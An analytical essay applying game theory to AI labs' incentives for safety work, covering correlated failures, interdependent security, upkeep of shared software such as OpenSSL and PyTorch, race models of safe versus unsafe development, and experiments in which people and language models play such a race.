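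Whether rivals gain or lose from an accident may depend on its scale. Ho, Qiu and Tang (2013), in *Do airlines always suffer from crashes?*, found that rival airlines' share prices rose after crashes with few deaths but fell after large disasters.

These studies measure what happens to a firm when another firm fails alone, whereas B in the table above follows only a joint failure. Suppose instead that a backlash of 80 follows any failure and falls on both labs. Private care is then worth 12, because it prevents a lone failure in which the lab would lose 240. Repairing the shared fault for both labs is still worth 9, but repairing it only for itself is worth 8, since the lab still suffers the backlash from its rival's accident. The lab therefore prefers to publish the fix, as it will whenever this kind of backlash exceeds M. If labs resemble airlines, the temptation to withhold a fix is greatest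 for faults that cause small accidents and disappears for faults that cause disasters, though a lab may not know in advance which kind it has found.

When any failure hurts everyone, correlation can even benefit the labs. In the blog post *Safety and performance with competing managers*, two firms can each take a risk that triples its payoff from 1 to 3 but adds an independent 50% chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. If both take the risk, they avoid disaster only a quarter of the time and earn 0.75 each on average. They would each earn 1 if both were safe, but each gains by taking the risk whatever the other does. If a single common fault caused both disasters, a case the post doesn't consider, the firms would avoid disaster half the time and earn 1.5 each on average. Neither would then have a reason to propose that both be careful, even though everyone else would still face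 a 50% chance of disaster.

### Is blame diluted when many fail?

The best evidence for F comes from car recalls. *Hiding in the Herd*, by Kaitlin Wowak and colleagues, analysed 3,117 recalls over 48 years and found that 73% came in clusters. The first recall in a cluster brought a stock-market penalty up to 67% larger than later ones did, and the later recalls were penalised least when they came soon after the first. In August 2017, for example, Ford recalled cars over leaky fuel tank valves, and Honda and Chrysler announced recalls within days (Roddel 2021, *Automakers delay recalls to minimize stock penalties*).

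This is good evidence that a firm fares better when others have the same trouble, but it concerns announcements, and a carmaker chooses when to announce a recall. It may delay announcing a known defect until another firm has announced a recall. The first recall in a cluster might also tend to involve a more serious defect, which would explain some of the difference. For AI labs, the closest parallel is the timing of disclosure. A lab that has had an incident would rather not be the first to disclose one, but once it has done so, it gains if others turn out to have had the same trouble. Even a purely selfish lab might therefore urge its rivals to search their own logs for similar incidents.

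Regulators can provide relief too. In *Too Many to Fail?*, Brown and Dinç followed the largest banks in 21 emerging markets from 1994 to 2000. Governments took over or closed 40 of the 164 private banks in that period. A government was less likely to do this to a failing bank when the country's other banks were weak. As the health of the other banks rose from the 25th to the 75th percentile, the rate of takeovers and closures rose by roughly 15 to 40%. This figure does not carry over to AI, because governments may have special reasons to be lenient with banks, such as the cost of rescuing many at once. But a government that relied on several labs' models might be just as reluctant to shut them all down.

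Such leniency would give labs less reason to look after shared components. With F = 80 and no backlash, repairing the fault for both labs is worth 1 instead of 5, and escaping it alone is worth 4 instead of 8. Private care is still worth 8, because a lab that fails alone gets no relief. Leniency can also give firms a reason to choose the same risks.

A government that has to be lenient to a group can still treat its members differently. *Let the Worst One Fail* (Philippon and Wang, 2021) studies a government that cannot credibly refuse to rescue banks. If each bank's help depends only on its own performance, no credible scheme can stop all of them from taking as much risk as possible. If the help depends on performance relative to other banks, each bank has a reason to be more careful than its rivals, and the government may be able to get the result it wants. To apply this to AI labs, a regulator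 would have to rank them by how careful they had been, which would be difficult after a common-cause failure that struck careful and careless labs alike.

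## Private care and the upkeep of shared components

A lab's private care is wasted if something else would have brought the lab down anyway, such as another lab's failure or a fault in a shared component. Safety spending by others can therefore make a lab's own spending more valuable.

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) builds a game on this idea, with airline baggage as the main example. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 in 1988 travelled in a bag from Malta through Frankfurt and London, and nobody inspected the bag at either airport. Pan Am could have screened every bag its own passengers checked in and still have lost the plane.

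### The interdependent security game

Each of two players decides whether to invest in security at a cost c. A player that doesn't invest has a probability p of causing itself a loss L, and a probability q of causing the same loss to the other player. A player that invests no longer endangers itself or the other player, but the other player can still cause it a loss. Each player can suffer the loss only once, just as a second bomb cannot destroy a plane that has already been destroyed.

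If the other player has invested, investing saves pL. If the other has not, a player that doesn't invest expects to lose pL + (1 − p)qL, and one that does invest expects to lose qL. Investing then saves

pL + (1 − p)qL − qL = p(1 − q)L.

Investing saves a player an expected loss of pL if the other player also invests, but only p(1 − q)L if the other does not, because with probability pq both failures would have happened and preventing one would have left the other. So a player invests whatever the other does if the cost of investing, c, is below p(1 − q)L, and never invests if c is above pL. Between those two values, there are two Nash equilibria, one where both invest and one where neither does.

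In Kunreuther and Heal's numerical example, p = 0.2, q = 0.1 and L = 1000, so the bounds are 180 and 200. The table gives each player's expected cost when investing costs 185.

| Expected cost to A, B | B invests | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A invests** | 185, 185 | 285, 200 |
| **A does not** | 200, 285 | 280, 280 |

This is a coordination game, like the audit that is worthless when half-finished. Under the replicator dynamics, investing spreads if more than a quarter of players invest at the start. If the cost were between 200 and 280, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

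The range with two equilibria is narrow when contamination is unlikely. If q were 0.01, it would run only from 198 to 200. The range also depends on the assumption that the loss can happen only once. If losses added up, investing would save pL whatever the other player did. For labs, the assumption fits a failure that would close or cripple the company, but not outages, since two outages cost a lab roughly twice as much as one.

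### More players, and tipping

The effect of adding players depends on how harm spreads. A bomb can destroy only one plane, but a computer virus can copy itself to every machine on a network. The table uses the same p, q and L, and shows the cost below which a player invests even if nobody else does. The upper bound is 200 throughout.

| Players | Harm reaches at most one other player | Harm can reach every other player |
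|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180 | 180 |
| 5 | 181 | 131 |
| 10 | 181 | 77 |
| 50 | 181 | 1 |

In the airline case, adding airlines makes a dangerous bag less likely to reach any particular one, which offsets the larger number of careless airlines. On a network, every unprotected machine threatens all the others, and the bound falls to p(1 − q)^(n−1)L for n players. With 50 players, protecting one's own machine is almost pointless if nobody else does the same. Even with five players, about the number of leading labs, the range with two equilibria is more than three times as wide as with two players.

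Sometimes a single player can move all the others to the better equilibrium, which is called tipping. Heal and Kunreuther (2003), in *You Only Die Once*, give an example with three airlines and L = 1000. Airlines 1 and 2 each have a 0.1 risk of a bomb on their own planes, and investing would cost each of them 85. Airline 3 is far more dangerous to the others, with a 0.5 chance of passing on a bomb, compared with 0.1 for each of the other two. While airline 3 doesn't invest, investing saves airline 1 at most 75. Once airline 3 invests, it saves at least 95, and the same is true for airline 2, so both follow. (The paper gives 90 instead of 95 because it doesn't split one of the risks between two possible victims, but the result is the same.)

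If airline 2's cost were 97, it would wait until airline 1 had also invested. Heal and Kunreuther call such a sequence a cascade. They also prove that if each player is equally likely to harm any of the others, the smallest group that can tip the rest consists of the players that impose the most risk on others. *Modeling interdependent risks* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2007) shows that this group is also the cheapest to persuade.

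Someone trying to tip the labs should therefore start with the lab whose failures would do the most damage elsewhere, which may not be the one that fails most often. But tipping cannot work on a lab whose cost of investing exceeds pL, because it wouldn't invest even if all the others were perfectly safe.

### Three labs and one shared component

Kunreuther and Heal's game describes spillovers, in which harm passes from one player to another. A small calculation with made-up numbers can show what a shared component adds.

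Each of three labs loses 100 if it fails. Each has a 0.20 probability of failing through its own faults, and there is a 0.10 probability that a fault in the shared component makes all three fail. Private care costs a lab 14 and cuts the risk from its own faults to 0.05. One repair of the component costs 20 and cuts the shared risk to 0.02. The two kinds of fault are independent, and a lab can fail only once.

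Private care helps only when the shared component does not fail. Before the repair, private care saves a lab 0.15 × 0.90 × 100 = 13.5, which is less than it costs. After the repair, it saves 0.15 × 0.98 × 100 = 14.7, so every lab buys it. The table shows a lab's expected loss plus its spending on private care, excluding the cost of the repair.

| Cost to each lab | No private care | Private care |
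|---|---|---|
| **Component not repaired** | 28.0 | 28.5 |
| **Component repaired** | 21.6 | 20.9 |

The repair costs 20 and makes private care worthwhile for the labs. Each lab's cost falls from 28.0 to 20.9, a saving of 7.1 each and 21.3 in all, so the repair is worth making. If the labs still took no private care after the repair, it would save each of them only 6.4, or 19.2 in all. Anyone who assumed the labs would keep behaving as they do now would therefore wrongly reject it.

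No lab would pay 20 to save 7.1. They could split the bill at 6.67 each, and in a group of exactly three nobody could free-ride on this agreement. If one lab refused, the other two would have to pay 10 each, which is more than the repair is worth to them. Like Hume's two neighbours, each lab knows that its refusal would end the project. Adding a fourth lab would bring free-riding back, because any three could cover the cost and the fourth could leave them to it. (Games in which contributions achieve nothing below a minimum are the subject of a later section.)

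The correlation between labs' failures is again a poor measure of the repair's effect. The repair cuts each lab's risk of failing from 28% to 7%, but the correlation only falls from 0.29 to 0.28.

I chose a cost of private care between 13.5 and 14.7 because outside that range the repair would not change whether labs took care. The range shrinks when failures are rarer. If all the probabilities were ten times smaller and the loss ten times larger, it would run only from 14.85 to 14.97. Repairing a shared component is therefore unlikely to prompt much private care unless the component was quite likely to fail.

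### When private care replaces the repair

Some kinds of private care become less valuable after a shared component is repaired. Kunreuther and Heal cite a model of fire protection by Peter Orszag and Joseph Stiglitz in which more public spending on safety leads homeowners to spend less. Vaccination can work similarly. If a disease spreads only between people and everyone else has had a fully effective vaccine, you have no reason to get vaccinated.

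Suppose each lab could monitor the shared component at a cost of 5 and catch 80% of its faults before they did harm. If the labs take no other private care, monitoring saves each of them 6.4 before the repair and only 1.3 after it. The labs would therefore monitor the component until somebody repaired it, and then stop.

Separate monitoring by each lab can be cheaper than repairing the shared component. If monitoring costs each lab 5 and a repair that gives the same protection costs 20, three labs would spend only 15 in total on monitoring. Five labs would spend 25, so the repair would be cheaper for the group, but it would save each lab only 5, so none would pay for it alone. A group of labs can therefore spend a good deal on safety and be fairly well protected while the shared component stays faulty.

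In practice, a safety measure can protect a lab from the failures of a shared component, such as a testing firm, and also be useful when that component works. Training a model to stop when it realises that its target is real limits the damage from a testing firm's mistake, and would be worth having even if the firm made none. Testing for open routes to the internet before an exercise, which Anthropic listed as a missed precaution, mainly protects a lab from the firm's mistakes and would matter less if the firm were reliable.

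### Total effort, the weakest link and the best shot

Several labs often contribute to a repair, and their incentive to do so depends on how their efforts combine. In *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004), Varian uses city walls to illustrate three cases. In the total-effort case, the city's safety depends on the sum of everyone's work on one wall. In the weakest-link case, each person builds a section, and the height of the lowest section determines whether the enemy gets in. In the best-shot case, there are several walls and only the highest matters.

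Suppose a shared component fails with probability e^(−x), where x is the effort that counts towards preventing failure and each unit of effort costs 1. Labs A, B and C would lose 100, 50 and 20 if it failed. A lab working alone would stop when one more unit cost more than it saved, which happens at a failure probability of 1% for A, 2% for B and 5% for C.

| | Who works without an agreement | Resulting risk | Risk that minimises the labs' total cost |
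|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | A alone | 1% | 0.6% |
| Weakest link | All three, no more than C wants | 5% or worse | 1.8% |
| Best shot | Any one of them | 1%, 2% or 5% | 0.6% |

Reviewing the code of a library such as PyTorch is close to a total-effort case, since every hour of review adds to the rest. The lab with the most to gain relative to its costs does all the work, and the others free-ride. If the others did some of the work, that lab would do less. It also stops too early, because it ignores what the others would gain from more review.

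**Weakest link.** Labs might share a secret, such as the answers to a private safety test or the details of an unfixed flaw. The secret is only as safe as the least careful lab keeps it. No lab free-rides, because doing less than the others lowers its own protection too. But no lab has a reason to be more careful than the least careful one, so if all of them are careless, none gains by being careful alone.

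Developing a better safety method is a best-shot problem, because one inventor is enough if they publish the method. Finding a fault can be similar. Once Anthropic's review had found the open internet connection in Irregular's tests, no other customer needed to discover it, though each still had to search its own transcripts for damage.

Varian treats the best-shot case as equivalent to total effort, with A doing all the work. But when efforts don't add together, B or C can end up doing it instead. If C alone does the work, A's expected loss is 5. A could reduce that loss to 1 only by starting from scratch and spending 4.6, which would leave it worse off, with a total of 5.6. The lab that cares least may therefore end up maintaining something everyone relies on.

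The order in which labs commit also matters. In the total-effort case, a lab that moves first can announce that it will do nothing and leave the work to the next. With only A and B, A would do this, and the risk would be 2% instead of 1%. Varian shows that moving in turn never makes the system safer in this case. In the weakest-link case, moving in turn leads to the best of the equilibria, because the first lab knows that the others will match it. So publicly announcing planned spending could help protect a shared secret, but it could reduce the total effort spent on a shared library.

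New entrants also have opposite effects under total effort and the weakest link. If labs differ in how much it costs them to improve safety, a larger group probably includes one with lower costs, which improves the outcome under total effort, and one with higher costs, which worsens the outcome under the weakest link.

### Who pays for shared software

In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues discuss an exception to free-riding called the "privileged group", which has enough resources and interest in a public good to provide it whatever others do. They have powerful states in mind, but the idea applies to companies too.

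In the example with three labs, suppose one lab stood to lose 300 instead of 100. It would take private care in any case, and the repair would save it 0.08 × 0.95 × 300 = 22.8. It would therefore pay the repair's full cost of 20, and the other two labs would each gain 7.1 without paying.

The history of open-source software suggests that a shared component can be neglected even when some of its users could easily afford its upkeep. OpenSSL, a library that encrypts traffic for much of the web, had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations when researchers disclosed its Heartbleed flaw in April 2014. Several large technology companies used it, and any one of them could have hired a team to maintain it. Within weeks of the disclosure, about a dozen companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Facebook, had each pledged at least $100,000 a year for three years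 to a fund for neglected projects.

For companies of that size, the earlier neglect probably wasn't a prisoner's dilemma, since maintaining OpenSSL would have been worth the money to any one of them. Each may have been waiting for another to pay, as with the $8 million fault. Or they may not have known how little support the project had, in which case nobody was deliberately free-riding.

The new fund didn't solve the problem. In December 2021, a severe flaw became public in Log4j, a widely used logging library maintained by volunteers. In May 2022, an industry group proposed a plan costing about $150 million over two years, and six companies pledged an initial $30 million.

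These cases probably exaggerate the neglect, because libraries that companies maintain well rarely make the news. In 2022, PyTorch moved to a foundation whose founding members included AMD, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. These companies sell chips or cloud services, or train models on a huge scale, so they benefit greatly from PyTorch being well maintained. OpenAI was not a founding member, although it had standardised on the library two years earlier. It has contributed through Triton, an open-source programming tool that newer versions of PyTorch use.

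A lab that pays to protect shared components may also gain benefits that its rivals don't. In April 2026 Anthropic pledged $4 million to open-source security organisations, along with much more in credits for using its models to find flaws. The credits help protect shared software, but they also promote Anthropic's product. Such private benefits make labs more willing to pay, though labs may then favour work that brings good publicity over routine maintenance.

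### Can labs keep sharing the cost?

When no lab will pay alone, an agreement has to make joining better than staying out. Naghizadeh and Liu (2013), in *Closing the Price of Anarchy Gap in the Interdependent Security Game*, designed a system of payments under which members of a network would choose the best level of security for the group. Each member would pay towards the investments that protected it. The system works only if everyone takes part, but a member may do better by staying out and benefiting from the security the others buy, as a fourth lab could in the example above.

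*Cooperative Security Against Interdependent Risks* (Gopalakrishnan and Sankaranarayanan, 2022) studies firms that face a similar choice between guarding their own links to partners and jointly removing the sources of risk. If firms know only their own costs and cannot see what others do, they all have an incentive to join a cost-sharing agreement. If costs and actions are public, there may be no way to share the costs that keeps every firm in the agreement, because a firm that sees others will pay can stay out. For labs, this suggests that publishing detailed security plans could weaken a joint fund, though only if a lab can benefit without joining.

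Repeated dealings can change the result. In the first prisoner's dilemma between two labs, each gains $1 million when both do their half of the audit, and a lab that leaves the other to audit alone gains $2 million. Suppose the labs face this choice every year, and a lab that shirks gets no more help from the other. A lab that shirks then gains an extra $1 million once but loses $1 million in every later year. Ignoring interest, it does at least as well by doing its half if the arrangement always has at least a 50% chance of lasting another year.

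Kunreuther and Heal left games with several periods as an open question, but it is a standard result in game theory that repeated play can sustain cooperation. Cooperation isn't guaranteed, since never auditing is also an equilibrium, and it requires each lab to see whether the other has done its part. Visibility invites free-riding in a single round, but over many rounds it lets labs punish free-riders. Labs can easily see contributions to an open-source library, but they can't easily see each other's checks on a testing firm. A lab that expects one company to win the AI race within a year or two also has less reason to care about losing help later.

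### Attackers who choose their targets

In all of these models, failures have fixed probabilities. That assumption fits a mistake like Irregular's, but a deliberate attacker looks for the easiest or most valuable target. If one lab improves its security, an attacker may move to another.

Labs can spend too much on safety when each tries to avoid being the easiest target. *Multidefender Security Games* (Lou, Smith and Vorobeychik, 2015) models defenders who each protect their own targets against an attacker who chooses the least protected one. Each defender wants to be slightly safer than the others, so in equilibrium, where one exists, they all protect everything fully, which generally costs far more than it is worth to the group. If a successful attack can also spread from one target to another, each defender's security benefits the rest, and defenders can spend too little. When targets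 in the model depended strongly on each other, spending could be far too low with a moderate number of defenders and close to the best level with many.

*Interdependent Defense Games* (Chan, Ceyko and Ortiz, 2012) adds an attacker to Kunreuther and Heal's game. If the attacker can strike only one target and any defender who expected a direct attack would invest in security, no fixed set of choices is stable. The attacker avoids protected targets, which then stop investing, and the attacker returns. In equilibrium, both sides therefore choose at random. When security doesn't protect a defender from harm that spreads from others, defenders whose failure would do more damage elsewhere tend to invest more often. They invest because they are more attractive targets, not out of concern for the others.

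Heal and Kunreuther point out that tipping is also easier when an attacker avoids protected targets, because players that don't invest become more likely to be attacked as others protect themselves.

None of these models includes a component that all the defenders share, but their logic suggests that such a component would be less secure than the labs' own systems. A lab can divert attackers to its rivals by protecting its own systems better than they do, but it gains no such advantage from protecting a library that they all use. The library also becomes a relatively easier target as labs make their own systems harder to enter, and one successful attack on it can reach all of them.

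The 2026 attack on LiteLLM fits this pattern, as does an earlier one on XZ Utils, a compression library that nearly every Linux system includes. Someone spent more than two years winning the trust of the library's only maintainer, who was unpaid, and then inserted a backdoor into the code. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered it by accident in March 2024 while investigating why logging in to a test machine took half a second longer than usual. The backdoor had not yet reached most of the computers that used the library.

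## Evolutionary race models with correlated disasters

Safety work can slow a lab down as well as cost it money. If several labs are racing for a large prize, a careful lab may lose to a careless one, and losing the prize may matter far more to it than the price of an audit. The models of private care and shared upkeep do not include this risk of losing the race.

### The race model

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race between two labs to dominate some area of AI. In each round, a lab develops either safely, which costs c and moves it one step forward, or unsafely, which costs nothing and moves it s steps forward, where s is greater than 1. The labs also split a benefit b from product sales each round, in proportion to their speed. The first to complete W steps wins a prize B, and labs that finish together share it. A lab that has been unsafe throughout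 has a probability p of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned. If it was unsafe in only half of the rounds, its risk is half as large.

In the full model, an unsafe lab can also get caught, in which case it earns nothing that round. Han and colleagues leave this out of their 2020 paper on incentives because they can explain short races without it. The table shows what the lab in each row earns per round on average.

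| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Always safe** | B/(2W) + b/2 − c | b/(s + 1) − c |
| **Always unsafe** | (1 − p) × [sB/W + sb/(s + 1)] | (1 − p) × [sB/(2W) + b/2] |

The prize is multiplied by s in the bottom row because an unsafe lab finishes in only W/s rounds, so it earns more per round.

The paper's usual values are b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5, W = 100 and B = 10,000. With these values and a disaster risk of 0.6, a safe lab earns 51 against a safe rival and 0.6 against an unsafe one, while an unsafe lab earns 61 against a safe rival and 30.8 against an unsafe one. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises almost entirely from the prize, which provides 50 of the 51 that each lab earns when both are safe.

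### Where the two thresholds come from

If the prize is large enough, b and c hardly matter. In units of B/W, a safe lab then earns 1/2 against a safe rival and 0 against an unsafe one. An unsafe lab earns (1 − p)s against a safe rival and (1 − p)s/2 against an unsafe one.

Two safe labs do better than two unsafe ones if 1/2 exceeds (1 − p)s/2, which means

p > 1 − 1/s.

Safe development is risk-dominant if it earns more against a rival equally likely to be safe or unsafe. That requires 1/2 + 0 to exceed (1 − p)s + (1 − p)s/2, which means

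p > 1 − 1/(3s).

*Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) derives both conditions. At s = 1.5, the risk thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Below 0.33 (the "innovation zone"), unsafe development spreads and earns the labs more. Above 0.78 (the "compliance zone"), safe development spreads and earns them more. Between the two thresholds (the "dilemma zone"), unsafe development spreads even though both labs would be better off if both were safe. In a calculation for a population of 100 labs, unsafe development made up 81% of behaviour in the long run when the risk was 0.75, and almost none when it was 0.9.

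The dilemma zone contains two different games. Up to a risk of 1 − 1/(2s), or 0.67 here, a lab gains by being unsafe whatever its rival does. Between 0.67 and 0.78, a lab prefers to be safe if its rival will be too, so a believable promise of safety from the rival would be enough to make it choose safety. Starting safe and then copying the rival does not help in a short race, because the copier loses ground in the first round and never makes it up.

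"Better off" refers only to the labs. On that basis, Han and colleagues warn that regulating a race in the innovation zone would destroy value. But if each lab's disaster also harmed the public by as much as the prize is worth, the lower threshold would fall from 0.33 to 0.11, and most of the innovation zone would disappear. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) proposes letting labs choose whether to make a binding safety commitment and punishing only those that break one.

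The innovation zone also depends on counting earnings per round, which makes sense if a lab that finishes early can start on something equally valuable. If labs cared only about what they earned from this one race, speed would matter only in deciding who finished first. The thresholds would then be 0 and 0.67, and two safe labs would do better than two unsafe ones at any level of risk.

### Why correlation drops out

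In the payoff table, p appears only as the chance that an unsafe lab loses its own earnings. When both labs are unsafe, a lab that survives keeps half of the prize even if its rival is ruined. A safe lab that loses the race gets no prize even if the winner then has a disaster. Each lab's expected payoff therefore depends on its own risk and its rival's speed, but not on whether their disasters coincide. Correlation cancels out for the same reason that it cancels out of a lab's expected loss pL.

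Han and colleagues tested what happens when labs share the setback from unsafe development, equally or unequally. In short races the results stayed the same. In long races, where earnings along the way matter more than the distant prize, sharing the setback made labs more willing to take risks. They conclude that holding unsafe labs responsible for bad outcomes would limit unsafe behaviour, at least in long races. The test varies who bears the setback from a disaster, not how often disasters coincide.

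Related models also treat disaster as an individual risk. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models the race on networks where labs differ in their connections, but only the labs that took the risk lose their benefits. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* contrasts the collective risk of climate change with the more individual risks of AI developers. That contrast is weaker for labs that depend on the same components.

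### If the survivor takes the prize

The following extension is an illustration with made-up assumptions, not a published result. It keeps the race for a large prize but lets a surviving lab take all of it when its rival has a disaster. Two numbers describe the correlation:

- ρ is the chance that two unsafe labs share a single disaster draw, so that both fail or neither does. Otherwise their disasters are independent.
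- σ is the chance that an unsafe lab's disaster also ruins a safe rival.

Two safe labs still earn 1/2 each, and an unsafe lab still earns (1 − p)s against a safe one. But a safe lab with an unsafe rival now wins if the rival has a disaster and the safe lab escapes it, which is worth p(1 − σ).

If two unsafe labs share a draw, each earns (1 − p)s/2, as before. If their disasters are independent, a lab that survives gets half of the prize when its rival survives too and all of it when the rival fails. It then earns (1 − p)s × [(1 − p)/2 + p], or (1 − p)s(1 + p)/2. Weighting the two cases by ρ and 1 − ρ gives (1 − p)s[1 + (1 − ρ)p]/2. Safe development is therefore risk-dominant when

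1/2 + p(1 − σ) > (1 − p)s[3 + (1 − ρ)p]/2.

The next table gives the results for s = 1.5. Its last three columns show the share of safe labs at which the replicator dynamics settle for each of three risk levels.

| | Two safe labs beat two unsafe ones above | Safety is risk-dominant above | Safe share at p = 0.5 | At p = 0.6 | At p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent disasters (ρ = σ = 0) | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0% | 55% | 100% |
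| Only unsafe labs fail together (ρ = 1, σ = 0) | 0.33 | 0.54 | 33% | 75% | 100% |
| The safe lab fails too (ρ = σ = 1) | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0% | 0% | 0% or 100% |

Most of the fall from the published 0.78 to 0.59 comes from giving the safe lab a chance to win after its rival fails, not from correlation. Being safe against an unsafe rival was worth nothing in the original model but is worth p here, so a dangerous rival also gives the safe lab an opportunity.

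Correlation among unsafe labs lowers the threshold further because an unsafe lab can profit from another's disaster only if it avoids disaster itself, which it cannot do if they fail together. Only the safe lab can then win the prize after a disaster. This can happen when two labs skip the same test of a shared library and a third lab runs the test and fixes its own copy.

A disaster at a careless lab can also reach a safe one, for example if an attacker breaks into the careless lab and uses its access to plant malicious code in a library that every lab runs. Being careful then no longer helps the safe lab inherit anything from the careless one, and the condition becomes exactly the published one, p > 1 − 1/(3s). At a risk of 0.7, safety can survive only if more than 82% of labs are safe at the start. A ban on the whole industry after one lab's accident would have the same effect on incentives.

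At s = 1.5, σ matters more than ρ. If unsafe labs always fail together, the threshold for safety is lower than under independence only when their disaster ruins a safe lab less than about 30% of the time. If ρ and σ rise together, as they might when labs share more components, the threshold rises steadily, from 0.59 when both are 0 to 0.67 when both are 0.5 and 0.78 when both are 1.

The 2026 failures at the testing firm Irregular suggest that σ can be below 1, because the damage depended partly on how each lab had trained its model. But those incidents ruined nobody, and σ cannot be estimated from them.

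A fault that strikes every lab with the same probability, whatever the labs do, does not change these thresholds, because it multiplies every payoff by the same factor, which cancels out when a lab compares its options. Correlation affects the choice in this race only if the chance or reach of a shared disaster depends on how carefully someone behaves.

### A wider dilemma and a mixed population

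Correlation between unsafe labs' disasters makes safe development more common, but it also widens the dilemma zone, which covers risks from 0.58 to 0.59 when disasters are independent and from 0.33 to 0.54 when unsafe labs fail together. With independent disasters, there is a good chance that at least one lab wins the prize, so taking risks can benefit the labs as a group. If the labs fail together, a second attempt doesn't improve that chance. At a risk of 0.4, for example, both labs would be better off if both were safe and their disasters coincided, but unsafe development would still take over.

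At higher speeds, labs whose disasters are independent can be more careful than is best for them as a group. With s = 2, safety becomes risk-dominant at 0.68, but the labs as a group would do better being unsafe up to 0.71. This comparison again ignores harm to anyone else.

The 55% and 75% in the table are stable mixtures, which the original race does not produce. With independent disasters and a risk between 0.54 and 0.67, a lab does best by being unsafe against a safe rival and safe against an unsafe one. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both Eyes Open*, study regulation with a closely related race model. They note that equilibria with one safe and one unsafe company exist for rare parameter values, and that their evolutionary method never selects them. Such equilibria are no longer rare once a survivor can inherit the prize. Risk dominance then implies less than it does in a coordination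 game, because above the threshold safe labs form a majority but need not drive out the unsafe ones.

### Faster races and more labs

The table below gives the risk above which safety is risk-dominant for speeds other than s = 1.5 and for races with more than two labs. It shows whether the order of the three cases also holds in these settings.

| Labs in the race | s | Independent disasters | Only unsafe labs fail together | Safe labs fail too |
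|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.94 |

In a two-lab race, the thresholds for the three cases fall in the same order at every speed s. The middle case always has the lowest threshold, because sharing a draw can only lower what unsafe labs earn from each other. The published threshold, 1 − 1/(3s), is where safe and unsafe development earn the same in the case where everyone fails. At that threshold with independent disasters, a lab's payoffs against a safe rival and an unsafe rival add up to 1/2 + p if it is safe and 1/2 + p/6 if it is unsafe, so the independent case has a lower threshold than the case where everyone fails. The gaps between thresholds shrink as s grows, because a large enough speed advantage makes unsafe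 development attractive at almost any risk.

Adding labs matters more. In the rows for three and five labs, the surviving unsafe labs share the prize, and safe labs share it only if every unsafe lab fails. A strategy is risk-dominant here if it earns more when every possible number of safe rivals is equally likely. If a lone safe lab faces four unsafe rivals, each with a 0.6 risk of disaster, all four fail 13% of the time when their disasters are independent and 60% of the time when they coincide. Correlation confined to unsafe labs therefore lowers the threshold by 0.21 in a race of five and by 0.06 in a race of two.

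The last column is the same as in the original model, for which Han and colleagues give the threshold 1 − 1/(N × H × s), where N is the number of labs and H is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. They explain that the threshold rises with N because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe lab, which then wins. Adding labs makes safety harder to sustain in every column, but much less so when careless labs can only fail together.

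### People playing the race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han (July 2026), reports an experiment in which pairs of online participants, playing for money, acted as rival companies in a version of this race. Each round, they chose between a safe move of 1 step and an unsafe move of 1.5 steps. Two safe players earned 1 unit each in a round, and two unsafe players earned 2. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6.

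The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The player who had gone further won 100 units, and tied players split the prize. Only a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything that player had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the player's share of unsafe moves multiplied by the treatment's maximum probability, which was 10%, 60% or 90%.

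Each of these three maximums falls in a different zone of the race model. Over the expected nine rounds, two players who were always safe would earn 59 units each. Two who were always unsafe would each expect to earn 61 at a maximum risk of 10%, 27 at 60% and 7 at 90%. If players had to be either always safe or always unsafe, the dilemma zone would run from 13% to 66%. Players should therefore have chosen the safe option much more often in the 90% treatment than in the 60% one.

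From the second round on, participants made unsafe moves 64.0% of the time in the 10% treatment, 55.8% in the 60% treatment and 56.4% in the 90% treatment. The preregistered comparison between the 60% and 90% treatments showed no difference. Participants' choices among gambles before the race, a standard measure of willingness to take risks, did not predict unsafe play either.

The researchers recruited 471 people and analysed data from 338, excluding most of the others because they ran out of time. They added the 10% treatment after seeing the results of the other two. Participants in that treatment played unsafely more often, but the groups also differed in other ways. For example, South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group. In regressions that controlled for nationality and other characteristics, the maximum risk no longer had a clear effect.

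In one of those regressions, the odds of an unsafe move were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had made one. People whose first move was unsafe also tended to make more unsafe moves later. These findings are exploratory, and Domingos and Han do not claim that they are causal.

Their own evolutionary model adds two strategies that copy the rival's last move, one starting safe and the other starting unsafe. When payoffs strongly guide imitation, the model predicts that always-unsafe players will dominate at 10%, copiers who start unsafe at 60%, and copiers who start safe at 90%. The model fits the human results best when payoffs guide imitation only weakly and players often experiment at random. The race model may be right about the direction of the incentives but greatly overstate how sharply people respond to them.

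### Language models playing the race

*Humans Are More Diverse*, from August 2026, repeated the two-player race with language models. It compared 420 sequences of play from seven models with 340 from the human experiment. In the first five rounds, people made unsafe moves 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73% and 83% for the three Gemini models.

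Similar averages can come from very different behaviour. GPT-5.4-nano had nearly the same average as people, but more than half of its sequences didn't fit any of the eleven common patterns that the researchers found. People showed all eleven and were more varied than any of the models. Claude Opus 5 came closest to the theory's sharp switch, with almost every move unsafe at low risk and almost none at high risk.

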